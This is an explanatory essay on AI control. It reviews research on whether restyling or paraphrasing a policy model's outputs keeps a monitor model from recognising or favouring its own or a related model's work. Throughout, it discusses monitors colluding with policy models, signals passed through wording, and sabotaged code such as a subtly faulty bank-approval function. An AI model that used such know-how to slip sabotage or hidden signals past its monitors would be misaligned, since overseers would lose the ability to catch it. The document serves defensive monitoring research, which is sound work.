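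Comparing answers to the same prompt made the models easier to tell apart. Modarres and colleagues subtracted the average embedding of all eight responses to a prompt from each response's embedding, leaving what was distinctive about it. Accuracy on the paraphrased and stripped text rose from 41.90% with the ordinary embedding to 59.39%. A monitor does not normally have eight answers to compare, but it could compare an output with how it would have done the task itself, and no filter on the input prevents that.

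### Closely related models

Companies often monitor a model with an older or smaller one from the same family, so it matters whether models in a family write alike. Modarres and colleagues compared four Llama models in pairs. The models were hard to tell apart even before filtering. Using all the features, the classifier scored 62% to 71% on the raw text, 57% to 67% after stripping, and 55% to 60% after both filters, compared with 50% for guessing.

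Other related models are much easier to tell apart. On raw text, the classifier separated Claude Haiku 4.5 from Claude Sonnet 4 with 83% accuracy, and two versions of Mistral Small with 94%. It also separated models from their distilled students, which are smaller models trained to imitate them. For a Mistral teacher and student, accuracy was 99.7% on raw text, 98.6% after stripping and 83.1% after both filters. The classifier still reached 98.4% on the stripped text using behavioural features alone, so the two models' outputs probably differed in length or repetition, which the stripping rules don't change. For the other two teacher-student pairs, accuracy after both filters was 66% and 63%.

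Finally, the team fine-tuned two small models on mathematics and varied the strength of the change. Stronger changes made the models easier to distinguish from the originals. Models with neighbouring strengths were hard to tell apart, with accuracy near 50% for Llama and around 56% for Qwen.

Low accuracy at telling related models apart is only partly reassuring. It might mean that a monitor cannot distinguish its own work from a related model's, so a monitor that is lenient towards its own work could be lenient towards the related model's too. This confusion helps only if the monitor would judge the related model's work strictly.

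### What a classifier's success means for a monitor

All these figures describe a classifier trained on about 640 labelled responses from each of the eight models, which only had to choose among those eight. Its success shows that the filtered text still contains enough information to identify the model that wrote it. A monitor reads one output without a list of candidate authors, and it may not attempt to identify the author. Even recognising the author may not change its score. Only a test on the monitor itself can show whether it recognises or prefers restyled work.

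The figures can also understate the risk. Logistic regression is a weaker classifier than a frontier model, so a low score would not prove that the text no longer reveals which model wrote it. The earlier *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025), by Sun, Yin and colleagues, shows how much a stronger classifier and more data can improve identification. It fine-tuned a language model on 10,000 responses from each of five 2024 models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. That classifier identified the author 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% by chance.

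Removing punctuation, formatting and extra spaces lowered the accuracy only to 95.1%. Shuffling the remaining words into a random order left it at 88.9%, so word choice alone was enough to identify which model wrote most responses. ChatGPT favoured "certainly" and "overall", for example, while Claude favoured "according to" and used common words such as "the" and "of" less often than the other models. Accuracy was still 91.4% after another model paraphrased the responses and 91.8% after they were translated into Chinese. Only summarising each response in one paragraph lowered it sharply, to 58.1%, and a summary would also leave out most of what a monitor needs.

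Sun and colleagues also ran the reverse test, replacing all the words with a placeholder and keeping only the headings, bullets, bold type and similar marks. The classifier still recognised the author 73.1% of the time. So formatting reveals a lot about the author, yet removing it lowers the classifier's accuracy by only two points, because the words carry almost all of the same information.

The two studies differ too much to compare directly. Sun and colleagues had fewer candidate models, about fifteen times as much training text per model and a stronger classifier. When they used logistic regression on words and word pairs instead, their accuracy was 85.5%, which suggests that the classifier accounts for much of the gap. The cautious assumption is that stripping hides less from a capable monitor than the 2026 figures suggest.

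Models from the same family are harder to tell apart. Sun and colleagues' classifier was right 59.8% of the time when choosing among four sizes of the Qwen2.5 model, where chance is 25%. Training can also make unrelated models write alike. Fine-tuning a Llama and a Gemma model on the same dialogues written by ChatGPT reduced the classifier's accuracy in telling them apart from 96.5% to 59.8%. A monitor bought from another company may therefore still have a style similar to the policy model's.

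### Fingerprints in code

Tihanyi, Cherif and colleagues (2025) found in *The Hidden DNA of LLM-Generated JavaScript* that stripping surface features from code does little to hide which model wrote it, even though code has stricter rules than prose. They collected 50,000 server programs from 20 models and made two versions of each, one without comments, spacing or formatting and one with shortened names. Accuracy in identifying the model was nearly the same for both, so they published detailed results only for the version with shortened names.

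With 20 candidate models, Tihanyi and colleagues' best classifier for the shortened-name version was 83.6% accurate, compared with 86.0% on the original code and 5% by chance. With five models from OpenAI's GPT family, its accuracy fell from 95.8% to 90.0%. They think the classifier relies on how a program is organised and how values pass between variables. In a sample from three models, programs by the same model overlapped about twice as much in this respect as programs by different models. This is indirect evidence, since it does not show which features the classifier used.

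These were whole programs written from scratch, which gave each model many choices about structure. A ten-line fix to someone else's code allows far fewer, so its author is probably harder to identify.

### How comments and names affect an AI reviewer

Comments and names in code can mislead even a monitor that isn't colluding with anyone, which is a reason to strip them besides hiding the author. Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, asked six models from 2024 and early 2025 to judge whether short competition programs were correct. They first removed all existing comments, then added a misleading comment or changed the names without altering what the program did. The table gives the percentage of incorrect Python programs that four of the judges correctly rejected.

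| Judge | No comments | With the comment "correct code" | With random 24-letter names |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 63.1 | 51.0 | 55.4 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 63.5 | 51.8 | 51.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 80.7 | 65.3 | 69.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 83.5 | 58.1 | 81.9 |

Adding a comment with two words of self-praise made every judge miss more errors. Even when Gemini was asked to write test cases before judging, the comment lowered its score on incorrect programs from 69.7% to 63.0%. A filter that deletes the comment eliminates this effect.

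Comments can also produce false alarms. When a comment described the wrong task, GPT-4o accepted only 59.8% of correct Java programs, down from 86.5%. It also rejected more of the incorrect ones, so the comment's main effect was to make it reject more programs overall.

These judges are old, and *Bias in the Loop* (2026) notes that findings on superficial cues in code often cover only one kind of bias or one task. Information around the code still affects newer models. In *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026) found that labels such as the author's job title changed the verdicts of all eight models they tested on identical code. They cite earlier work in which the newest models resisted misleading comments inside the code, but this is unsettled, so a developer should test its own monitor with false comments before deciding that it can safely read comments.

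Renaming is more awkward because it can bias the monitor. The random names in the table made the judges more lenient towards correct and incorrect programs alike. For GPT-4o, Gemini and Claude, the average of the accuracies on correct and incorrect Python programs fell by only 1.5 to 3.5 points, so most of the change was a shift in leniency. Resetting the monitor's threshold using filtered honest work could correct much of that shift, but not the loss of accuracy. Gemini became slightly stricter with one-letter names, but from two letters upwards it became more lenient as the names grew longer. A name like "v7" may be long enough to make it more lenient.

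Hiding names can also make code harder for a monitor to understand. *When Names Disappear* (2025) reports that it made models worse at predicting what a program would do when run, although names do not affect how a program runs. One possible reason is that familiar names help a model recall code it saw in training. If so, part of the drop occurred because the test programs were well known, and a monitor's understanding of a new patch would suffer less.

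*Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation* (2026) cites an experiment with older code models in which misleading names did more harm than random strings. In the paper's own case study, Claude Opus 4.6 kept plausible but wrong names when it reconstructed obfuscated code. These results favour renaming by fixed rules over asking a model to tidy the names, since the model may copy misleading names into the clean version.

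Honest comments, however, can be very useful. *On the Impact of Code Comments for Automated Bug-Fixing* (2026) found that models were up to three times as accurate at fixing bugs when comments were present in both training and use. Comments that explained how the code worked helped most. Fixing a known bug is a different task from spotting sabotage, and the author of a sabotaged patch has a reason to explain it falsely. Still, the result suggests that deleting every comment could substantially weaken a monitor.

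In that study, a language model wrote many of the comments, for code that had none. A filter could similarly delete the policy model's comments and have a trusted model write new ones from the stripped code. The monitor would get an explanation without any of the policy model's wording, although the trusted model might misunderstand the patch.

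## Rewriting the output with a separate model

Fixed rules leave most of the policy model's wording unchanged. To change it, the developer needs another model, the rewriter, to restate the policy model's output. The monitor then reads only the restated version.

Using a language model to rewrite the output brings risks that a rule-based filter, such as a program that deletes comments, does not. For example, the model might correct a line of code because it looks wrong.

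### Writing and checking a rewrite

The developer chooses a trusted model to restate the output. The developer clearly separates the output from the rewriter's instructions, because the output may contain text intended to steer the rewriter.

The rewriter's instructions have to rule out improvements. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, a study of what paraphrases can pass from one model to another, Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) told their rewriter to "preserve the original intent without distortion", that its views on the content were irrelevant, and to output only the paraphrase. This works for prose, but the intent behind buggy code is usually for it to work, so instructions for code should ask for the same behaviour, mistakes included. It probably also helps to hide the user's request from the rewriter, though not from the monitor, because a model that knows what the code is for may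 fix it.

The next step is a fidelity check. In that study, another model, GPT-4o mini, compared each paraphrase with its original and scored it from 0 to 1. It was told to mark down refusals, added remarks, hedging and missing content. The team discarded any paraphrase that scored 0.95 or less. A filter would instead have the rewriter model produce a new paraphrase.

The judge accepted 84% to 87% of paraphrases of plain statements about subjects such as bridges and microscopes, so a rewriter would need about 1.2 attempts per sentence. It accepted only 39% to 59% for sentences hostile to dolphins or eagles. Many of these rejections were unnecessary, since a second judge, GPT-5 mini, would have accepted between a third and a half of the rejected paraphrases.

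A long text needs more retries. If each sentence independently has an 85% chance of passing, a 20-sentence note passes as a whole only about 4% of the time. Checking each sentence and redoing only the failures takes less compute, but it keeps the sentences in the policy model's original order.

The second judge rejected 1% to 2% of the paraphrases that the first had accepted. Most were merely clumsy, but a few changed the meaning. A sentence about moving money away from dolphins became one about moving money towards them, and a statement that dolphins sickened the writer became a description of sick dolphins. If the second judge rejected 2% of sentences, it would reject at least one sentence in about a third of 20-sentence notes.

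If several attempts to rewrite a passage fail, the developer can leave a marked gap in the text or send the output to a person. The monitor should not receive the original, because the policy model could then get unfiltered text through whenever it wrote something hard to restate.

### Rewording, paraphrase and summary

A rewriter can change a little or a lot. Suppose an agent's note includes the sentence "I turned off audit logging in staging because it slowed the tests, and I haven't turned it back on." (Staging is a company's test copy of its system.)

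| Kind of rewrite | Possible result | What it keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Light rewording | "I disabled audit logging in staging since it was slowing the tests, and I have not re-enabled it." | Every claim, the order, the emphasis and roughly the length |
| Full paraphrase | "Audit logging is still off in staging. I disabled it to make the tests run faster." | Every claim, but not necessarily the order or emphasis |
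| Summary | "I adjusted the staging setup to speed up testing." | What the rewriter takes to be the main points |

Sun and colleagues found that a summary hides the author best. This summary is accurate, but it leaves out the one fact the monitor needed.

The three kinds of rewrite require different amounts of understanding. A model can reword a sentence about audit logging without identifying it as important, but a model that summarises the note may leave the sentence out unless it does. If a trusted model could reliably pick out the details that matter for security, the developer could use it as the monitor. A weak trusted model is therefore poorly suited to summarising.

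Khatib, Vasilescu and colleagues (2026), in *Using Mutation-Analysis to Examine an LLM's Ability to Summarize Code*, measured how often small details of code appear in a summary. They made 150 small changes to 50 short, human-written programs and had a model explain each program in plain English before and after the change. A person then compared the two explanations to see whether they reflected the change. GPT-4's explanations reflected 49.3% of the changes and GPT-5.2's reflected 85.3%. For changed operators, such as "less than" becoming "greater than", the figures were 44% and 88%.

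A monitor would do worse than this, because it would have one summary and no earlier version to compare it with. The programs were also easy. In a separate test on programs written mostly by GPT-4, the same model's explanations revealed 76.5% of changes to single functions but only 17.3% of changes to multithreaded programs. Khatib and colleagues did not run GPT-5.2 on the harder programs. A developer who has a trusted model write comments for stripped code should expect similar omissions.

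Some of GPT-4's explanations were too vague to show the change. Others described what such code normally does, even though this code no longer did it. The policy model's wording can also cause inaccurate explanations. One altered program printed the contents of customers' shopping carts but kept the label "Wallet:", and GPT-4 described it as printing their wallet balances.

### A fault at one value

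Suppose a bank asks a coding agent for a function that decides which transfers can skip a second person's approval. Transfers below €10,000 can skip it, and transfers of €10,000 or more cannot. The agent writes:

```
def can_skip_approval(amount):
    if amount <= 10000:
        return True
    return False
```

The only fault is the comparison, which should be "<" instead of "<=". As written, it lets through a transfer of exactly €10,000 without a second person's approval, so someone who knew about it could move any sum in steps of €10,000.

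A faithful rewriter might produce this:

```
def f1(v1):
    return not (v1 > 10000)
```

The names, layout and form of the comparison differ, but the function gives the same answer for every amount. An honest monitor can still find the fault by comparing the function with the bank's request. A careless rewriter might instead end the function with "return v1 < 10000". That version does what the bank asked, so the monitor would be right to approve it, but the bank would then deploy the faulty original.

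| Amount | Should it skip approval? | Original | Faithful rewrite | Careless rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| €9,999 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| €10,000 | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| €10,001 | No | No | No | No |

A summary might describe the function as letting small transfers skip approval. That is true of both the faulty function and a correct one, so the summary doesn't reveal the fault. A worse summary would state that transfers under €10,000 skip approval, which is the bank's rule but not what the code does.

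Nobody seems to have measured how often models silently correct code when asked only to paraphrase it. When asked to repair code, they tend to change more than they should. *Large Language Models for Programming* (2026) reports that models asked to fix a bug also changed unrelated code. *If It's Not Buggy, Don't Fix It* (2026) found that models repeatedly looking for bugs were so biased toward finding them that they broke correct programs. A rewriter told to leave faults alone should make fewer of these unneeded changes.

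The evidence on prose is better. Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, wrote 940 pairs of documents that differed only in whether the models agreed with the central claim, and asked 22 versions of models from eight families to summarise them. Every version reported the claim faithfully less often when it disagreed with the claim, by between 3.8 and 32.3 percentage points. Some softened the claim or added a correction, which a reader could notice. Others reported the opposite of what the document said, with no sign of the change.

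The effect was largest on health, science and social bias. When the open-weight models had to answer a question about the document, their average gap was 30.6 points on safety-related claims but 9.5 points on facts and mathematics. A wrong comparison in a payment function is probably closer to a mathematical error, so silent correction in code is possible but may be fairly uncommon.

Telling the model to be faithful helps somewhat. In the same study, an explicit instruction raised faithfulness by a median of 8.8 points across fifteen models, but it made five of them less faithful. One of these, Gemma-3 12B, had often restated a claim accurately and then added a separate disclaimer. The instruction banned all comments, and the model became less faithful when it couldn't add disclaimers. A rewriter should therefore have a separate place to record its doubts, which would also be useful to an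 honest monitor. Similarly, *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?* (2026) found that when models transcribed images of documents, telling them not to correct typos reduced the errors that the typos caused by roughly 30% to 50%.

### Checking rewritten code by running it

With code, the developer can check whether two versions match by running them instead of relying on another model's opinion. In differential fuzzing, a program generates many inputs, runs both versions on each and compares the results. Dristi and Dwyer (2026), in *A Differential Fuzzing-Based Evaluation of Functional Equivalence in LLM-Generated Code Refactorings*, did this for six models' rewrites of Python code, with 1,000 inputs for a whole program and 2,000 for a single function. A rewrite failed if its result differed from the original's on any input.

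Dristi and Dwyer set aside the rewrites that timed out or did not compile. Of the rest, between 19% and 35% behaved differently from the original, depending on the model. The tests that came with the programs missed 202 of these 933 faulty rewrites. They had asked for faster or simpler code, which tends to require larger changes than a paraphrase does, and the best of their models was GPT-4o. A current model that tries to change nothing should do better, but these results are a good reason not to assume that its rewrites preserve behavior.

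Random inputs are a poor test of the bank's function, because only €10,000 reveals the difference between the original and the careless rewrite. If the fuzzer tried 2,000 random whole-euro amounts between €1 and €1,000,000, it would have about a 0.2% chance of trying €10,000. The developer should also test every constant in the code and the values on either side of it.

The check can miss differences in a program's side effects. Two versions of the database patch could return the same rows while only one switches off the security log. The check therefore also has to compare log entries, file changes and network requests. It has to run both versions in isolation because the policy model wrote one of them.

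A simpler check only looks at whether parts of the original, such as its function signatures and error handling, are still there. *REFINE* (2026), which tested models on restructuring code, reports high pass rates on checks of this kind but says passing them does not prove the code behaves the same. The most common failure was the loss of critical assertions, which stop a program when something is wrong and would be useful for an honest monitor to see.

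The rewriter can also make mistakes when copying long stretches of data. *Verbatim Data Transcription Failures in LLM Code Generation* (2026) explains that if a model has a small probability ε of making an error at each token, the chance of copying T tokens perfectly is roughly (1 − ε)^T. At one error per 10,000 tokens, a model copies a 10,000-token table correctly only about 37% of the time. An ordinary program can copy the data instead, while the rewriter handles the surrounding text.

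The checks and exceptions make it hard to justify having a model rewrite code. Fixed rules can change names and layout more safely, so the developer can use the model only for comments and notes, where rules have little effect.

### The trouble with a stronger rewriter

A weak rewriter may miss the detail that matters, as GPT-4 did in about half of the altered versions of the short programs. A stronger one would keep more of the details, but if it is as capable as the monitor, the developer may be unable to rule out that it colludes too. It could pass on a signal from the original output, leave out the evidence, or add a signal of its own. Using a copy of the policy model as the rewriter would mean relying on the same model whose output is being filtered.

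A stronger model isn't always more faithful either. In tests by Zahraei and colleagues, the gap between claims a model agreed with and claims it didn't was 7.2 points for Llama 3.1 8B and 26.1 points for Llama 3.1 70B. Having the larger model reason before writing increased its gap to 40.7 points. The researchers suggest that larger models hold stronger beliefs and are better at noticing when a text conflicts with them. So a strong rewriter is more likely to change a strange detail to fit its beliefs, while a weak one is more likely to miss the detail.

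The dilemma is less severe when the rewriter has less to do. A weak trusted model can probably reword a note one sentence at a time, especially if a program first replaces the numbers, file names and commands with placeholders and puts them back afterwards. Because the model cannot change these details, it does not need to understand why they matter.

Another option is to have a strong untrusted model write the paraphrase and a weak trusted model check it. Comparing two sentences is usually easier than writing a good paraphrase, so the trusted model could catch some missing evidence. But this check compares only meanings, so it cannot detect whether the untrusted model chose its words for some other purpose.

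### The rewriter's own style

A paraphrase is usually in the rewriter's style. Tripto, Venkatraman and colleagues (2023) gave early evidence of this in *A Ship of Theseus*. They collected texts by people and by six language models, and had four paraphrasers rewrite each text three times in succession. The paraphrasers were two general language models (ChatGPT and PaLM 2) and two specialised paraphrasing models (Dipper and Pegasus).

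A classifier then predicted which of the seven sources had written each text. Its F1 score was 0.77 on the originals, and the table shows the score after each round.

| Rewriter | How it worked | One round | Two rounds | Three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Whole text | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.29 |
| Dipper | Whole text | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.29 |
| PaLM 2 | Whole text | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.37 |
| Pegasus | One sentence at a time | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.47 |

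Most of the change came in the first round. After that, ChatGPT's rewrites lowered the score by only 0.02 a round, while the specialised paraphrasers kept removing the original style for longer. Running the same language model over a note again therefore adds a model call and another chance of error for little benefit. Pegasus had the smallest effect. This fits the idea that rewriting sentence by sentence hides less of the author's style, but Pegasus was also a different and smaller model.

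Paraphrasing changed style more than content in every case. Tripto and colleagues measured content by comparing embeddings, so this result is reassuring about paraphrasing in general but is little evidence that single details are preserved. For example, changing "below €10,000" to "up to €10,000" would hardly change an embedding.

The paraphrases had also moved towards the rewriter's style. After one round of paraphrasing with ChatGPT, the classifier's score fell by 57.1% when the original author counted as the right answer, but by only 6.9% when ChatGPT did, because ChatGPT had mostly replaced other styles with its own. Texts that ChatGPT had originally written kept their style better than those of some other models.

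These models are now very old, and the effect was milder in formal writing, which a coding agent's notes probably resemble. Still, the result suggests that the rewriter should not come from the same model family as the policy model, because it may then leave the style largely unchanged. A rewriter from the monitor's family could be worse, because it would make every output look more like the monitor's own, including outputs from models whose style the monitor would never have mistaken for its own.

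### What a faithful paraphrase can carry

A rewriter's preferences can also affect its choice of words in ways that readers are unlikely to notice. The evidence comes from research on subliminal learning, in which one model acquires a trait by training on another model's output, even though that output seems unrelated to the trait. Cloud and colleagues showed this in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (2026). For example, a "teacher" model that favoured owls wrote sequences of numbers, and a "student" model trained on them came to favour owls too.

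Gisler and colleagues tested in March 2026 whether faithful paraphrases could do the same. The teacher was GPT-4.1 nano, instructed to love a particular animal. Claude 4.5 Sonnet wrote 1,000 sentences on unrelated subjects, and the teacher paraphrased each one several times. The team discarded paraphrases that failed its fidelity check or contained words connected to the animal. They trained another instance of GPT-4.1 nano on 10,000 of the rest, and a comparison model on paraphrases by a teacher with no such instruction. They then asked both students 50 questions about their favourite animal, 200 times each.

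Students of the dolphin-loving teacher named dolphins 19.1 percentage points more often than the comparison students. The increase was 11.1 points for eagles, 2.6 for elephants and 2.1 for wolves. The 3.6-point increase for owls was not statistically significant. The transfer was about as strong when the paraphrased sentences insulted the animal. In the dolphin case, students still named dolphins 18.1 points more often.

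The second judge only audited samples from the dolphin and eagle experiments and did not filter the training data. Among the paraphrases of insults to dolphins that it rejected, the team found seven that had softened or reversed the criticism, about 0.3% of the accepted sample. Errors that rare are unlikely to explain the result, but people did not check the paraphrases more generally, and subtle differences in meaning could remain.

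The bias passed between two instances of one model through training. The student's weights changed over ten passes through thousands of examples, and it was not acting on a message in the paraphrases. A monitor normally reads an output once and its weights stay the same, so the experiment does not show that a monitor could pick up anything from a single paraphrase. It also does not show that a policy model's traits survive rewriting by another model, because the biased model did the rewriting.

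It does show that a rewriter's output can pass a strict fidelity check and still carry a trace of the rewriter's preferences, so the developer still needs to trust the rewriter. The risk becomes more direct if the developer later trains the monitor on rewritten outputs, perhaps to get it used to their style. If the rewriter is a copy of the monitor, this would be close to the arrangement Gisler and colleagues tested.

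Using a rewriter from another family should reduce this risk but may not remove it. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, trained small models on number sequences and found that preferences can pass between different models. When the teacher and student came from the same Pythia model, 97% of students favoured the chosen animal more than any comparison student did, with a median increase of 35.3 points among them. When the two models differed in both their starting weights and the order of their training data, this fell to 19%, with a median increase of 0.8 points.

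In another experiment, the student learned from the probabilities that the teacher gave to every possible next token, and Tang and colleagues found no consistent advantage for pairs from the same model. A rewriter passes on only its finished text, so the experiment with number sequences is the closer comparison. However, neither experiment used paraphrases, and most of the detailed tests used a model with only 160 million parameters.

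## Whether a monitor still recognises its own work after rewriting

Classifiers can often identify the author of a paraphrased text, but a monitor may not recognise its own work after paraphrasing. Most of the evidence on whether it does, and whether recognition makes it more lenient, comes from research on AI judges, which are models that grade answers, usually by choosing the better of two.

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour its own outputs over those of other models or people. It is harmless when the judge's own answer is better. Mahbub and Feng call it harmful when the other answer is objectively better, for example when a judge prefers its own wrong answer to a correct one. The harmful form is the closest this research comes to a monitor approving a bad patch written by a copy of itself.

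### The self-recognition hypothesis

*LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) proposes that LLM judges favour their own outputs partly because they recognise them. The paper defines both self-recognition and self-preference purely by behaviour, so a model could prefer its own text without recognising it. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 wrote summaries of news articles. Each model then chose which of two summaries was better and, separately, which one it had written. GPT-4 correctly identified its own summary 73.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

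Panickssery and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 on 500 examples, which raised the models' accuracy at recognising their own summaries above 90%. The better a model became at recognising its summaries, the more it preferred them. Models trained on unrelated tasks, such as counting vowels, followed the same trend. The researchers say that this supports their hypothesis without proving it. They suggested testing it further by paraphrasing a model's text to make it harder to recognise, then measuring the preference again.

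Recognition was much weaker when models read one output at a time, as a monitor usually does. Only GPT-4 could tell the authors apart at all, and it almost never said a summary was its own, even when it was. These are old models, but most of the later experiments also use pairs of outputs, so those experiments probably overstate how easily a monitor would recognise a single patch.

### Replacing two words

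Mahbub and Feng ran a version of the suggested test with two small judges (Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B) and three larger ones (Llama-4-Scout, Llama-4-Maverick and DeepSeek-V3). The models answered 2,086 multiple-choice questions about passages of around 4,200 words, giving a reason for each answer. Each judge then compared its own answer with another model's while able to see the passage. The analysis covers only pairs in which exactly one answer was correct. The judges saw every pair in both orders, and the researchers dropped any verdict that changed with the order, so that a tendency to choose the first answer would not be mistaken for self-preference.

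DeepSeek-V3 chose its own answer in 73% of its comparisons, but that answer was the better one in 66%. The small models chose their own answers less often than those answers were better, and only the three larger judges showed harmful self-preference. Recognising an answer and preferring it had a correlation of 0.63 across about 6,700 verdicts in harmful cases, but this doesn't show that recognition came first. A judge asked which answer it wrote may pick the one it agrees with, which it would also pick as correct.

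In the experiment, another model, Llama-3.3-70B, replaced two words in the judge's answer with synonyms and left the rival's answer unchanged. Across the five judges, self-recognition fell and the rival's correct answer was chosen more often. The table shows the results for four further judges, in per cent.

| Judge | Correct verdicts in harmful cases, before | After | Recognised own answer, before | After |
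|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Small-24B | 26.8 | 33.5 | 8.3 | 7.1 |
| Kimi-K2 | 28.8 | 32.2 | 67.0 | 65.9 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 28.3 | 31.4 | 76.2 | 72.9 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 60.6 | 63.9 | 46.2 | 42.8 |

Every judge improved slightly after the edit, but GPT-OSS still preferred its own wrong answer in more than two thirds of these cases. Mistral-Small improved the most, although it hardly ever recognised its own answers even before the edit. That is hard to explain if lost recognition was the main reason for the improvement.

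A judge might also be less likely to choose an edited answer because the edit made it worse. To separate this effect from lost recognition, Mahbub and Feng showed the same pairs, before and after editing, to judges that had written neither answer. These judges' preferences changed much less than the author's, whereas both should have changed about equally if the synonyms had damaged the answer. Mahbub and Feng also hired 30 people to compare the two versions of 500 answers, with five people rating each, and found no detectable difference in quality.

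This control makes lost quality an unlikely explanation, but it doesn't establish that lost recognition is the cause. A model that got a question wrong may also be unsure when judging answers to it, and any small change can sway an unsure judge more easily. A stricter control would make the same edit to another model's equally wrong answer and have the same judge assess it.

Hiding authorship can also remove a judge's preference for its own answer when that answer is correct. Across all pairs with one correct answer, including those where the judge's own answer was correct, accuracy rose for six of the nine judges. It fell by 2.8 points for DeepSeek-V3 and by 1.1 for Llama-4-Maverick, two of the three judges that had shown harmful self-preference.

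### Restyling code

Mahbub and Feng ran a similar test on short Python programs, with Llama-3.1-70B and Llama-3.3-70B as judges. Each comparison paired a judge's own faulty program with a correct program from one of six other models. A separate model, Qwen3-Coder, restyled the code, for instance by turning a loop into a single expression, but kept the comments. The researchers ran the restyled programs on each problem's test cases and discarded the 2% whose output had changed.

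Llama-3.3-70B became more accurate against five of the six rivals, and Llama-3.1-70B against three. Neither became less accurate against any. Against GPT-3.5 Turbo, Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy rose from 22.7% to 54.5%. Its self-recognition there went from 13.6% to 14.3%, so the restyling must have helped in some way other than reducing self-recognition. Across the twelve combinations of judge and rival, self-recognition fell in seven, rose in two and stayed the same in three.

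The experiment seems to have used very few programs. One reported rise, from 37.5% to 50%, is what one extra correct verdict out of eight would produce. Still, this experiment is the closest to a filter for a coding agent, because a model other than the judge rewrote the code and a program checked that its behaviour had not changed. It suggests that restyling code can make a judge less likely to favour its own mistakes, whatever the reason.

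### When the judge rewrote its rival's answer

When Mahbub and Feng had the judge paraphrase its rival's answer, so that both answers would be in the judge's own style, self-recognition and harmful self-preference both went up. They had expected both to fall, since removing every difference in style should help more than a two-word edit.

Mahbub and Feng's explanation is that a judge can tell two answers apart by what they claim as well as by how they are written. Suppose a question asks why a character left the village, and the judge answered that he was afraid while its rival answered that he was ill. Once both answers read alike, they differ only in the reason they give, and the judge picks fear because it reached that conclusion itself. Mahbub and Feng call this shared belief, where a belief is just the answer the model would give.

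They then tested style against belief by pairing the judge's chosen option with reasoning the rival had written for it, and the rival's option with reasoning the judge had written. The three larger judges were more likely to choose the rival's correct option when it came with their own reasoning, so style still influenced them. By contrast, the two small judges kept their wrong answers more often when the rival had written the supporting reasoning.

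This reversal does not show that a trusted model's rewriting would fail. In this experiment, the judge itself rewrote only the rival's answer, giving it the judge's own style. A filter would instead put everything the monitor reads into a third model's style. Mahbub and Feng say they did not explore the effect of altering both answers. A monitor also normally has only one answer to review, so it cannot fall back on picking the one it agrees with, although it can still approve a patch because it agrees with it.

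*Beyond the Surface* (2025) is the closest test of rewriting by a third model. DeepSeek-V3 rewrote two models' answers in a shared style, first "attractive" and then humorous. The judges' self-preference scores fell to 1.4% and 7.2% with the attractive style and to 1.2% and 5.9% with the humorous one. The study suggests that the content of the answers may explain the remaining bias. A filter would not use either style, since a joke about a disabled security log could make the incident seem less serious, but the experiment shows that a third model's rewriting can reduce self-preference.

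### How much of the effect is favouritism

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* that most measured self-preference comes from the judge's difficulty with the questions rather than from favouritism. To find harmful cases, researchers select the questions that the judge answered incorrectly. The judge tends to find these questions hard, so it is also likely to judge other models' answers to them badly. It may therefore prefer its own wrong answer because it can't recognise the right one.

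Their control replaces the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. The judge compares each of the two with the same correct answer, and the difference in how it votes is the self-preference that remains:

excess = P(judge votes for its own wrong answer) − P(judge votes for another model's wrong answer).

The team applied this to the data or methods of four earlier studies, including those of Panickssery and colleagues and Mahbub and Feng, with 37,448 pairs in all. On average, 89.6% of the measured self-preference also appeared when the wrong answer was somebody else's, and the remaining 10.4% appeared only when it was the judge's own. Half of the experiments lost statistical significance, and 44% showed no bias or a bias against the judge's own answers. The table gives some of the results. The first two columns of figures are average probabilities in per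 cent, and the last is the difference in percentage points.

| Task | Judge | Votes for its own wrong answer | Votes for another model's wrong answer | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long passages | Qwen2.5-7B | 30.0 | 36.5 | −6.5 |
| Long passages | Llama-3.1-8B | 33.5 | 41.1 | −7.6 |
| Long passages | Llama-4-Scout | 35.3 | 28.8 | 6.5 |
| Python programs | Llama-3.1-70B | 37.8 | 31.3 | 6.5 |
| Python programs | Llama-3.3-70B | 38.7 | 29.7 | 9.0 |
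| General knowledge | Llama-3.3-70B | 65.4 | 42.1 | 23.3 |
| General knowledge | Qwen2.5-72B | 62.0 | 42.7 | 19.3 |

On the long passages that Mahbub and Feng used, only Llama-4-Scout still favoured itself. This fits their finding that the small judges showed no harmful self-preference. The rerun did not include DeepSeek-V3 or Llama-4-Maverick as judges, so it is unclear how much of the effect would remain in the two most capable of the original five models.

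The 10.4% average is a poor guide to large models, which are more likely to be used as monitors. Llama-3.3-70B kept more than a third of its measured bias on general-knowledge questions, although this result is based on only 58 questions it got wrong. Both judges from the restyled-code experiment also kept a statistically significant excess on Python programs. They therefore had a real preference that restyling could reduce, but it was much smaller than the raw figures suggest.

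The synonym experiment is less vulnerable to this challenge. It compared the same judge on the same questions before and after an edit, so the difficulty of the questions cannot explain the change. But the new control shows a limit to what a filter could achieve by hiding the author. Llama-4-Scout gave 35.3% of its vote to its own wrong answers and 28.8% to other models' wrong answers. If a filter hid the author perfectly, the first figure should fall to about the second, and the judge would still be wrong more than a quarter of the time.

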